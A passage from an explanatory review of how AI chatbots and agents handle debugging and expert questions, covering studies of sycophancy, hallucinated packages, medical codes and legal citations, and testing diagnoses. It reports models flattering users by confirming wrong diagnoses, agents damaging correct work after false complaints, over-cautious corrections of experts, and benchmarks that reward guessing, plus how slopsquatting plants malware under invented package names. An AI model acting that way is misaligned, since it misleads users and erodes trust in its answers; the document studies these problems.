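But the request for standardisation code was a leading question, and it still led to over-reliance. Leading questions help when the user's idea is right. Open questions avoid planting a wrong idea, but ChatGPT sometimes answered them with more than ten possible solutions, which the students struggled to sort through in the time they had.

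The participants' scores on a five-question machine learning quiz beforehand correlated strongly with the performance of their final scripts (r = 0.93), but their self-rated experience did not. With only eight people, the exact figure means little. The study also had no group working without ChatGPT, so the students who knew more might have done just as well alone.

User knowledge seems to matter with much stronger assistants too. *SWE-Journey* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play four types of user in long programming projects. On average, coding assistants passed over 75% of the tests for requested features when the simulated user was a software architect, and under 25% when the simulated user could not code. Wrong diagnoses are probably only part of the reason, since people who can't code also find it harder to say what they want or to notice that something is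 missing.

### Sycophancy and training on approval

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. One likely source is the stage of chatbot training that comes after the model has learned from text. People compare or rate answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they preferred. This rewards correct answers if people can recognise them, but someone who believes that the model they are training underfits may well prefer an answer that agrees, and can rate it before running any code.

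*Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), a study of coding agents that make too many changes, summarises research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that assistants trained on human feedback often agreed with the user's stated view, endorsed weak arguments, and gave up correct answers when the user objected. Human preference data could reward this behaviour.

*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) describes a public example of sycophancy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model for many ChatGPT users, because the update had made the model too sycophantic. OpenAI said the cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

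### Two chatbots, one of them told to agree

Bo and colleagues then tested how sycophancy affects people who are debugging. They recruited 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each student worked on two faulty scripts for 10–15 minutes each, using a different chatbot for each script. The researchers balanced the order and the pairing of chatbots with scripts.

One script trained a random forest to predict high incomes, much like the script in the earlier study. The other used logistic regression to predict which wines were good. Logistic regression multiplies each column by a weight, adds the results and turns the total into a probability.

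| | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | Overfits, because nothing limits the trees | Underfits, because the penalty on complexity is too strong |
| Scale of the columns | Does not matter | The most serious fault |
| Balance of the two categories | 10 to 1 | 55 to 45 |
| Other faults | Unshuffled split, categories not converted to numbers | Extreme values in the training data |

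Some beliefs, such as that the columns needed scaling, were therefore right for one script and wrong for the other.

In the wine script, weakening the penalty had no clear effect until the student also scaled the columns. A student who correctly diagnosed underfitting could therefore apply the right fix, see no improvement, and abandon the diagnosis.

Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. Before each reply, a separate model read the student's question and a list of the script's faults and some common misconceptions about it. It then gave the chatbot notes on what the student seemed to believe and misunderstand. The sycophantic chatbot had instructions to affirm the student's beliefs even when they were flawed, and never to correct the student or hint at a better answer. The other chatbot had no such instructions, and the notes alone made it inclined to correct mistakes.

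Researchers compared a sycophantic chatbot with another chatbot on 80 questions that contained misconceptions. Another model judged the sycophantic chatbot more accurate on 23% of them and the other chatbot more accurate on 68%. On 80 open questions, the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

To compare results across the two scripts, the researchers measured how much of the possible improvement each student achieved:

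improvement = (student's F1 − original F1) / (best F1 − original F1)

If a script starts at 0.16 and the best version reaches 0.32, a student who gets to 0.24 has closed 50% of the gap, and one who ends at 0.08 has scored −50%.

Students using the less sycophantic chatbot closed 49% of the gap on average. Those using the sycophantic one closed 5%, which was not significantly different from no improvement. Results varied widely, with standard deviations of 41 and 63 percentage points respectively, so some students using the sycophantic chatbot must have made their script worse.

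The students asked questions containing misconceptions and acted on the chatbot's advice about equally often with both chatbots, but the quality of the advice differed. Over-reliance made up 47.4% of the interactions with the sycophantic chatbot and 3% of those with the other.

One student asked the sycophantic chatbot a misconceived question about the wine script, and the chatbot confirmed the idea and supplied irrelevant code. The student thought they were on the right track and spent several more exchanges trying to make the code run. The student later said, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

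The researchers also asked students to rate 12 statements about the script, such as that the model overfits, from certainly false to certainly true before and after using each chatbot. With the less sycophantic chatbot, students' confidence moved significantly towards the right answers, mainly because they became less sure of wrong beliefs. With the sycophantic chatbot, it did not change significantly. The number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly between the chatbots, so the effect was on how strongly students held their beliefs. Sycophancy did less harm to students who often used chatbots in daily life.

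Seventeen of the 24 students (71%) did not notice the sycophancy. Twelve saw no difference between the chatbots, and five saw a difference in something else, such as formatting or tone. Students felt that the less sycophantic chatbot gave them more alternative ideas and improved the script more, but they rated the two about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. One student blamed their own questions for their poor result with the sycophantic chatbot. If users can't tell the difference, their ratings give developers little reason to prefer the chatbot that corrects people.

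Correcting the user doesn't always work either. One student told the less sycophantic chatbot that the forest could not be overfitting because the data had only six columns. The chatbot corrected this, but the student ignored the advice and later rated the chatbot unreliable. The student could have seen evidence of overfitting, because the students' screens showed scores for both training and test data. In the paper's sample display, the F1 score for the smaller category is 0.78 on the training data and 0.13 on the test data.

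### What the experiment exaggerates

The sycophantic chatbot agreed because the researchers told it to. Real chatbots do not have such instructions, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they could not compare their chatbot with the withdrawn version of GPT-4o. The other chatbot had unrealistic help in spotting misconceptions, because it received notes based on the solutions and not just the code and the question. An ordinary chatbot would probably fall somewhere between the two, so the gap between 5% and 49% is likely larger than the gap between any two real products.

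The instructions to students also made sycophancy matter more. In pilot tests, the two chatbots had behaved alike when people asked open questions such as "tell me what's wrong with the code", so the researchers encouraged students to begin with their own theories. This is realistic for people who have a theory, but the pilot tests suggest that leaving the theory out of the question is a simple precaution, because the chatbot then has nothing to agree with.

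All 24 students were 20 to 23 years old and attended the same university. They used each chatbot for only about 15 minutes, which may explain why so few noticed the sycophancy. They may also have learned what faults to look for from the quiz, since some of its statements named real ones.

The most useful result is that the students behaved similarly with both chatbots. This makes it hard to argue that they did worse with the sycophantic chatbot because they asked it worse questions or trusted it more. Whether an ordinary chatbot causes the same harm depends on how often it fails to correct people, which other researchers have measured more directly.

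### Whether newer models correct the user

Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026), in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, gave five models 538 short, faulty Python programs, each with a diagnosis that was either correct or confidently wrong. One program moves a walker through a grid and crashes whenever the walker has to turn back, because the code calls a method named `to_back` that is defined as `to_backt`. The wrong diagnosis placed the error in the code that handles right turns. Qwen3-Coder rewrote that code as instructed, and the program still failed nearly all its tests.

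The table shows the share of programs each model repaired.

| Model | With a correct diagnosis | With a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 96% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 60% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90% | 66% |
| GLM-5 | 87% | 56% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 74% | 58% |

The three open models (Kimi, GLM and Qwen) did worse with a wrong diagnosis than with none. They mostly labelled the wrong diagnoses incorrect when asked to judge them separately, so they could often recognise the mistake but did not act on it when writing the repair.

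The test made it hard for the models to object to the user's diagnosis, because they had to return only code and used little or no reasoning. They could still ignore the diagnosis and repair the real fault, as GPT-5.3 Codex usually did. Jaiswal and colleagues also report that more reasoning did not help, but they capped each reply at 5,000 tokens, and several models used these up before writing any code. The result is therefore weak evidence about models that have enough tokens to reason and still write the code.

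Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, found the same pattern outside programming. They collected 300 false statements from 21 fields and presented each one to eight models, first alone and then as part of a routine request, such as a writing task. GPT-5.1 corrected 96% of the statements presented alone and 10% of those in a task. The rate fell from 99% to 68% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 99% to 80% for Qwen3.5-Plus, the most consistent model.

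These figures probably exaggerate the problem. The routine requests included an instruction that discouraged unsolicited comments, so they came close to asking for the silence that the researchers counted as failure. The researchers also tried up to ten versions of each request, so the rate for a single request may be lower. Still, Chen and colleagues distinguish this effect from sycophancy, because the model is focusing on the task rather than deferring to the user's opinion. That focus alone may lead a model to write standardisation code when a user asks for it.

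Some models have become much better at rejecting questions that make no sense. BullshitBench, published by the AI comparison site Arena, has 100 such questions that use real terms from software, medicine and other fields. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of them, GPT-5.4 48%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 37% and the weakest model 2%. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every company accepted such questions at least half the time before the third quarter of 2025.

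Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had one of the two largest drops in Jaiswal and colleagues' test, from 90% to 60%. The two tests are very different, but the contrast suggests that a model that rejects nonsense may still accept a plausible wrong diagnosis. Users' wrong diagnoses are usually plausible. None of these tests includes the newest models, which may well do better.

A user's mistaken suggestion can do more harm when the model is an agent, because agents change files as well as reply. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies how agents damage correct work after a user wrongly complains about it. It scores the harm an agent does to the workspace, whereas earlier studies of sycophancy scored only the text of the reply.

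### When the user is the expert

A chatbot that questions every diagnosis would also be a nuisance. An engineer who asks how to fix underfitting has often already looked at the training loss, and may know things about the data that the chatbot can't see. In Jaiswal and colleagues' test, all five models repaired more programs when given a correct diagnosis than when they had to find the fault themselves. A model that overrode correct diagnoses would lose that benefit.

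Agents also misdiagnose problems when the user hasn't suggested a cause. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 real coding sessions and found cases where agents blamed a faulty cache for build failures in particular files. It attributed 41% of misdiagnoses to agents settling too quickly on a plausible explanation. A user who knows the project may be the only one able to correct the mistake.

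In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) tested methods that make models look for false assumptions in questions. The methods that caught more false assumptions also rejected more true ones. When Gemini 3 Flash searched the web to check assumptions in questions about cancer, it recognised 96% of the false ones but accepted only 31% of the true ones.

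The researchers also read 100 real questions to chatbots and found a false assumption in about 13%. They used this share to weight the quality of the answers, which they rated from 1 to 5:

overall score = 0.13 × score on questions with a false assumption + 0.87 × score on the rest

Suppose 13% of questions contain a false assumption. A cautious chatbot might score 5 on those but only 3 on the rest, because it keeps correcting people who are right. Its overall score would be 3.26. A chatbot that simply answers might score 1.5 on the questions with a false assumption and 4.9 on the rest, or 4.46 overall. Simply answering was also the best method in the researchers' own results.

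The conclusion depends on who is asking. With these invented scores, the cautious chatbot would score higher if more than about 35% of questions contained a false assumption, which is unlikely among experts but quite possible among beginners debugging their first models. The score treats both kinds of mistake as equally serious, but an unnecessary correction takes only a few seconds of an expert's time, while a beginner can lose the whole session if the chatbot confirms a wrong diagnosis.

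A chatbot can't easily tell whether a user is an expert or a beginner. Asking users to rate their experience may not help much, since these ratings did not predict results in the study of eight students. The evidence in the conversation is a better guide. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) treats the user's explanation as one possible cause to investigate. In an ordinary chat, the model could answer the question about underfitting and add that a training score of 0.78 and a test score of 0.13 point to overfitting. If the user has given no scores, the model could first ask for the training score. An expert would have it at hand, and a beginner would learn to check it.

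## Invented facts and false confidence in law, medicine and other expert fields

Language models often guess the cause of a programming or training error instead of first asking for information such as the training score. They also guess about court cases and medical records. Researchers have counted the resulting errors in several expert fields, and there is now a reasonable explanation of why models guess.

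### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of first author Adam Tauman Kalai, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

The explanation starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. It can learn spelling from patterns across millions of documents, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it can only know those it has seen. If many of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, many others probably do not appear at all. Kalai and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that a pretrained model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of them wrong,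 even if the text contains no errors. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know." Later training reduces hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers then choose between models using tests that reward guessing.

Suppose a model is 30% sure of an answer. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns none. Guessing is the better choice however unsure the model is. If the test also takes away L points for each wrong answer, the guess is worth

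0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × L

If a model's guess has a 30% chance of being right, and a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining scores zero, the guess scores 0.3 − 0.7L on average. This is below zero when L is more than 3/7, or about 0.43, so the model does better to abstain. With a penalty of one point, the guess loses 0.4 points on average. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes guessing worthwhile only when the model is more than t sure. A penalty of 1 sets this threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 9 sets it at 90%.

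Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, which tests whether models can repair real software bugs.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a short account of the same research, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two columns show each model's points per 100 questions under each kind of grading.

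| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | No penalty | Penalty of one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |

The accuracy ranking puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of more than about 0.04 points per wrong answer would reverse the order.

Benchmarks for diagnosis have the same flaw. In Bi and colleagues' test of root cause analysis, the mABC agent scored higher with Claude Haiku 5.5 than with GPT-6 Luna, although it gave far more wrong diagnoses with Haiku. Subtracting 0.27 points or more for each wrong diagnosis would have put Luna ahead.

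In the later paper *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested a simple remedy on four leading models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. This reduced all four models' wrong answers but also lowered their accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The researchers propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself, so that a model can guess when the penalty is low and abstain when it is high.

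The arithmetic is hard to dispute. The link from test scores to the behavior of finished models is plausible, but it rests on argument and not on experiment. GPT-5-thinking-mini shows that developers can produce a model that abstains half the time, regardless of what leaderboards reward.

### Packages and medical codes that do not exist

Invented names are the easiest hallucinations to count, because a name is either in the register or not. Churilov found that 3.6–5.0% of the software packages five recent models mentioned did not exist. The test reused questions from a study of 2024's models by Spracklen and colleagues, in which the average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The one open model in the new test, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the commercial ones. But the best model in the earlier study, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59%, so the lowest rate has barely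 changed in two years.

Attackers can exploit such names through an attack known as slopsquatting. Python and JavaScript programmers install packages from the public registries PyPI and npm. Anyone with an email address can upload a package to them, and nobody reviews a newcomer's first upload. An attacker asks a few models programming questions, collects the package names they invent, and uploads malware under those names. Later, a developer asks a model for help, copies the installation command from the reply, and runs the attacker's code.

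The five models had 104 invented package names in common, so a malicious package published under one of them could reach users of several companies' models. Churilov suggests that the models learned the names from the same tutorials or applied the same naming conventions too broadly. More than half of the 104 names differ from a real package's name by one character.

Attackers do not seem to have exploited invented package names much so far. Someone registered 25 of 2,282 such names within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public during that time, with no detectable effect. However, at least 23 of the names the models suggested had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

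Even a lookup can give a wrong result. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported higher hallucination rates, partly because they counted correct code as hallucinated. A package's name can differ from its import name, as with `opencv-python`, which programs import as `cv2`.

SNOMED CT is a medical catalogue that gives each disease, finding or procedure a numeric code, so that different computer systems can exchange records. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to find the medical terms in hospital discharge summaries and give the code for each.

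Between about 20% and 55% of the distinct codes a model produced did not exist. Counting repeats, the share was 11–19%, because real codes repeated more often. The second figure is a better guide to how often someone reading the records would see a false code.

A few lines of software could catch most of the false codes without consulting the catalogue. The last digit of a SNOMED code is a check digit, which a formula calculates from the others, and it was wrong in almost all of the invented codes.

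The models made up more codes when the researchers marked the terms to code than when the models chose the terms themselves. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share of distinct codes that did not exist rose from 25% to 34%. A model that chooses its own terms can skip the ones it doesn't know, while one that has to code a marked term may be more likely to make something up. Asking "What caused this crash?" is like marking a term, because it assumes that the model can supply a cause.

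With the terms marked, 45% of Opus's codes were correct, 14% did not exist, and 41% were real codes that the answer key did not accept. That 41% is partly due to the strictness of the key, which counts a slightly too broad code as wrong and which the researchers built largely with their own company's software. Still, most of the errors were real codes used in the wrong place, which a check digit cannot detect.

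To stop the models from inventing codes, the researchers had a program search the catalogue for the five closest matches to each term, and the model picked one. The number of invented codes fell to one each for the two Claude models and none for GPT-5.2. But the models found only 23–25% of the codes in the answer key, compared with 32–55% under the same system without the search.

### Legal citations since 2024

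The best-known hallucination rates come from law. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which Dahl and colleagues asked public chatbots about US federal court cases and found hallucination rates from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), commercial research tools that search legal documents before answering hallucinated less, on 17–33% of queries.

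These figures are out of date, and how much has changed since then depends on what the model has to cite. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) tested eight generations of ChatGPT models on the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked every citation. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were invented, compared with 1.23% for mid-2024 versions of GPT-4o. The rate then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Newer models also put more citations in each document, so a lawyer has more to check. These percentages are shares of citations in drafted documents, so they are not directly comparable with Dahl and colleagues' 58%.

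Language models seem to cite statutes more accurately than court decisions. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a reviewer found that 14.8% of the laws the models mentioned were invented or misquoted, compared with 66.9% of the precedents. Kalai and colleagues' account of rare facts would predict this difference, because there are far more decisions than laws and most decisions appear in few documents.

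*NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on Thai law. When citing from memory, the best models almost never invented a section of a statute, but one trained specially for legal work invented 11.1% of the sections it cited. When the models could search the statute book, the rate for the 13 commercial models fell to zero or close to it. The models that kept inventing sections, up to 23.8% of those they cited, rarely or never used the search.

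Invented citations still reach the courts. One public tracker cited in *Commit or Abstain?* lists 2,203 court matters that involve AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Such counts grow as more people use chatbots and judges become more alert to the problem, so the total doesn't show that the models have become worse.

A model's hallucination rate in one field is a poor guide to its rate in another. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), the share of invented academic references ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Yet Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate of invented packages among the five models in Churilov's test.

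### Real sources that do not support the claim

A real citation can also fail to support the sentence it follows. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that catches this. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each reply, another model asks a natural follow-up question, and the conversation runs for three turns.

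In the first three fields, the models have to cite a source for each factual claim. An automatic judge takes up to five claims from each reply, looks up the cited source, reads the full text where it can, and checks whether the source exists and supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as hallucinated. For example, one model wrote that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the right paper, but according to that paper, the answers to its questions should not change over time.

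In programming, a whole reply counts as hallucinated if it contains one invented package, import or function. For example, the function `pandas.read_jsonl` looks right but is not in pandas, a popular library for data tables.

| Hallucination rate | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
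| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

These were the strongest models in the test. Smaller ones did worse, and GPT-5-nano had the highest average rate, at 85.1%. The rates are high partly because half of the research questions came from papers with few citations, and because a true claim with the wrong source counts as a failure. The judge is also imperfect. In a sample of about 120 claims, it agreed with two human readers 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. Models released since then probably do better.

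The effect of search is clearest in the research questions, where Fan and colleagues report the two kinds of failure separately. With search, the share of claims whose source was missing or wrong fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. The share whose content the source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. Many papers exist only as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results, so they may have found the right paper and guessed its contents.

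Search made no improvement for GPT-5.2 in law or for Claude in programming, where the rates rose slightly.

In the fields that require citations, hallucination got worse as conversations went on. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first reply appeared again in later ones, because the model reads its own earlier answers as part of the conversation. Hallucinations became less common in longer programming conversations, which started with broad requests and narrowed to a particular function or error, leaving less room for invention.

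### What more reasoning changes

Reasoning before answering helped some of these models. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% without reasoning to 28.8% with a little reasoning. The rate did not fall steadily with more reasoning. It was 33.5% at the medium setting and 25.7% at the highest. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. Fan and colleagues point out that models that reason more also write longer answers with more claims, which creates more chances for error.

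Whether reasoning teaches a model when to abstain matters more for diagnosis. Fan and colleagues tested this with 350 short questions, some about artworks and papers they had made up and some about real but obscure ones. The models tended to abstain on the fictitious items and guess about the obscure ones. The researchers suspect that an obscure paper leaves a few traces in the training text, enough to make a guess worthwhile, while a fictitious one leaves none. Reasoning helped GPT-5.2, which abstained more often with it than without, but DeepSeek's models tended to abstain less often with reasoning.

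Lou and Shin bring together less encouraging evidence. They focus on people who go to court without a lawyer and leave out facts because they don't know which ones matter. They cite research by Yang and colleagues in which models given incomplete requests silently assumed the missing facts and answered 41.1% of the time. Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining, by 24% on average. Those results are from 2025, and the effect evidently varies between models.

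A bug report, like a layperson's account of a dispute, often leaves out relevant facts. If the training loss is missing, a model can assume a value and then reason soundly from that invented fact.

### Whether people notice

Readers catch some errors that models miss. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) had GPT-5.1 answer multiple-choice physics questions from screenshots, 100 times each. It chose the right answer in 76% of attempts on mechanics and 57% on electricity and magnetism. On two of the mechanics questions, it chose the same wrong answer all 100 times. Asking the model twice and comparing the answers would not have caught either error.

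Thirty-eight engineering students judged four of GPT-5.1's solutions, two right and two wrong, each with a short explanation. They rejected right solutions more often (16 of 76 judgments, 21.1%) than they accepted wrong ones (6 of 76, 7.9%).

Students who used AI tools more often were less accurate at judging the solutions (a correlation of −0.36). So were students who were more confident in their ability to spot hallucinations, although that result could be due to chance. With only 38 students and four questions, neither correlation is strong evidence, and frequent users may have been less accurate because they knew less physics.

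The students accepted few errors, but people probably accept more in ordinary use. The survey asked the students to decide whether each solution was correct, which few people do systematically when they want an answer. The students had also taken courses on the subject, and the question contained everything they needed to solve the problem. Deutsch and Oca cite a less favourable result for programming from Kabir and colleagues, who found that people overlooked the errors in ChatGPT's answers nearly 40% of the time and often preferred its answers for their clear, professional tone.

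### From a citation to a diagnosis

Most of the measurements above depend on a register, a database or a source that settles the question. A diagnosis usually has nothing comparable.

| Model's output | Where someone can look it up | What the lookup leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A package | PyPI or npm | Whether it is safe and does the job |
| A medical code | The check digit, then the catalogue | Whether it fits the patient |
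| A legal citation | A database of cases or statutes | Whether it supports the argument |
| "The model overfits" | Any textbook | Whether this model overfits |

A wrong diagnosis of a training run will usually blame a real problem, such as overfitting, that isn't the cause. Checking a textbook won't catch the mistake, because it will only confirm that overfitting exists. Similar errors in other fields include real medical codes attached to the wrong term and real papers that don't support the claim. These errors were more common than outright inventions.

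Kalai and colleagues' theory has a gap at the same point. They evaluate an answer using only the question and the answer itself, and they acknowledge that some errors depend on context the model never received. The two invented runs that end at a validation loss of 0.60 are an example. If overfitting and underfitting are equally likely, no amount of knowledge about machine learning would justify more than 50% confidence in either from that number alone.

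The scoring argument still applies. When a model is 50% sure of a cause, naming it does more harm than good on average if a wrong diagnosis hurts more than a right one helps. This is often the case, because the wrong fix can waste a two-day run, while asking for the training loss takes a minute. The model can also name both possible causes and say which number would distinguish them, but a grader who marks answers only right or wrong cannot reward that.

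Someone who checked one of Churilov's 104 names with a second chatbot might well have been given the same name again. Similarly, models that have learned from the same forum posts could tend to give the same diagnosis.

These percentages don't carry over to diagnosing software and training errors, because they depend heavily on the field, the model and the definition used, and none of the tests measured wrong diagnoses of a particular failure. The students' success at spotting errors doesn't transfer well either, because someone asking for a diagnosis seldom has the facts to work out the answer on their own.

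Search has fixed the problem of invented facts when the facts are public. A model that looks things up can learn whether a function exists, what an error message means or whether a library has a known bug, which should remove many invented details from debugging. But search can't find the training loss of a private run. For that kind of fact, a model needs a tool that reads the program's state, for example by printing the first row of a tensor. Even this doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis, since agents with full access to a system's records still invented causes.

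A fixed list of fault types, like the catalogue search in Born and colleagues' experiment, would probably stop a model from inventing new ones, but the model could still wrongly choose "overfitting" from the list. A web search could make that choice more convincing, because the model could support it with genuine pages about overfitting, none of which concern the user's run.

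## Testing a diagnosis before acting on it

The training run itself can usually show whether a model overfits, provided someone finds an observation that would differ depending on whether it does.

### From a list of causes to a test

Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a guide for engineers who run online services, describes a general procedure in which the engineer lists possible causes and tests them against the system's behaviour, repeating this until one remains.

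Language models are useful for listing possible causes of an error. *Chat-Debugging* (2026), a study of students who debug electronic circuits with a chatbot, notes that people at any level of experience struggle to think of several. A chatbot can suggest several at once. Some will be wrong, but the student can test them and tell the chatbot the results.

The next step is to find a test whose result depends on which possible cause is correct. In Google's example, an application cannot use its database, either because the network between them has failed or because the database refuses the connection. Logging in to the database with the application's credentials tests whether it refuses connections. Pinging the database's machine tests the network.

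Tests can also mislead. If a firewall admits only the application's machine, a ping from the engineer's own computer fails even though the network works. Turning on detailed logging can slow down a service that was already slow, and then it is hard to tell how much of the delay the logging caused.

Another rule is to make only one change at a time, as O'Reilly's *Put It in Action*, a checklist from the book *Debug It!*, recommends. The chatbot's script in the opening section made two, standardising the columns and shuffling the data. If the programmer had only standardised the columns, the score would not have changed, and the chatbot's explanation would have failed the test.

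In a major outage, Google tells engineers to get the service working first, for example by diverting traffic, and to save the evidence so they can look for the cause afterwards.

### Recomputing the odds

Suppose someone has trained a network to predict which customers will cancel, and knows only that its validation loss is 0.60. A chatbot says the network is overfitting. Because the network is large and the dataset small, the person gives overfitting a 70% chance and underfitting 30%.

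The person runs two quick checks. A fresh copy of the network still can't fit 20 examples after ten minutes, and the finished network's loss on its training data is 0.58.

To update the odds, the person multiplies each cause's side by the chance of that result if that cause were the real one. The chances below are rough guesses.

| Evidence | Chance if it overfits | Chance if it underfits | Odds (overfits : underfits) | Chance that it overfits |
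|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss only | | | 7 : 3 | 70% |
| Can't fit 20 examples | 5% | 40% | 7 : 24 | 23% |
| Training loss of 0.58 | 10% | 90% | 7 : 216 | 3% |

A network that has memorised thousands of examples can almost always memorise 20, so an overfitting network is unlikely to fail. Many underfitting networks can also memorise 20, which is why their chance of failing is only 40%. An overfitting network could still show a high training loss if the person mistakenly left dropout on when measuring it.

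The 3% is probably too low because the calculation treats the two results as independent. A bug in the code that computes the loss could have distorted both.

Either check could have supported the chatbot's diagnosis. If the copy had memorised the 20 examples, the chance of overfitting would have risen from 70% to 79%. A training loss of 0.05 would have raised it from 70% to 95%. An observation that is equally likely under both causes leaves the chance at 70%, however often the chatbot repeats it.

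### What a test is worth

If the next run takes two days and a wrong diagnosis wastes all of it, acting on the chatbot's answer immediately wastes 14.4 hours on average, because the answer has a 30% chance of being wrong. Measuring the training loss first and then choosing the likelier cause lowers that chance to 10% and the average waste to 4.8 hours. This takes a few minutes and saves 9.6 hours on average.

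Using only the 20-example check would leave a 21.5% chance of a wrong choice. Once the person knows the training loss, no result of this check would change the choice, but it still helps decide what to do about the underfitting. A network that is merely too small for the full dataset can usually memorise 20 examples, so failure points towards a bug or a bad learning rate.

Late failures tend to use the most compute. Wen and colleagues cite a study of 400 failed programs on a Microsoft platform, in which failures during model evaluation made up 24% of the total but used 81% of the processor time. Wen and colleagues' own system, Plumbline, looks for causes with small reruns that change one setting, and ends each diagnosis with the check that would catch the same problem again using the least compute.

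### Why models need prompting to test their guesses

Models often test a guess in ways that can't refute it. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen et al., 2026) adapted a 1960 psychology experiment in which people saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to find the hidden rule by proposing other triples. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 will be told that the triple fits, but it also fits the real rule, any three rising numbers. Trying 1, 2, 3 would show that the guess is wrong, because that triple fits only the real rule.

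All eleven models in the study mostly proposed triples that fitted their current guess. Prompting them to consider counterexamples raised the average share of rules they found from 42% to 56%. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and results for newer ones vary. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports a confirmation effect in six of nine models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5.

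Models also submit diagnoses too early. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) describes a test in which nine models diagnosed patients as evidence arrived piece by piece. When a model had submitted a wrong diagnosis too soon, the researchers showed it the evidence up to the point where there was enough to make the diagnosis. The model then ranked the right diagnosis first in 49–78% of these cases, depending on the model.

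An agent sometimes finds the right cause and then rejects it. In *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, one agent had identified the faulty service, with the correct starting time and a detailed description of its symptoms. It then dismissed the service in one line, claiming that its trouble had begun later, and blamed another. It could have tested that claim by comparing the two starting times.

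### An assistant that asks before it answers

The agent in *LLM-as-an-Investigator* works through these steps with the user. One part interviews the user and forms a diagnosis. Another keeps a weighted list of possible causes, including "other cause". A third looks for an observation that would count against the leading cause and turns it into a question.

The paper's running example is a water pump that sometimes fails to start but runs normally once started. The cause could be a faulty pressure switch or a worn capacitor, a part that helps the motor start. The agent can ask whether the motor is silent or hums during a failed start. A hum suggests power reaches the motor, which makes a faulty switch less likely but does not prove the capacitor is at fault.

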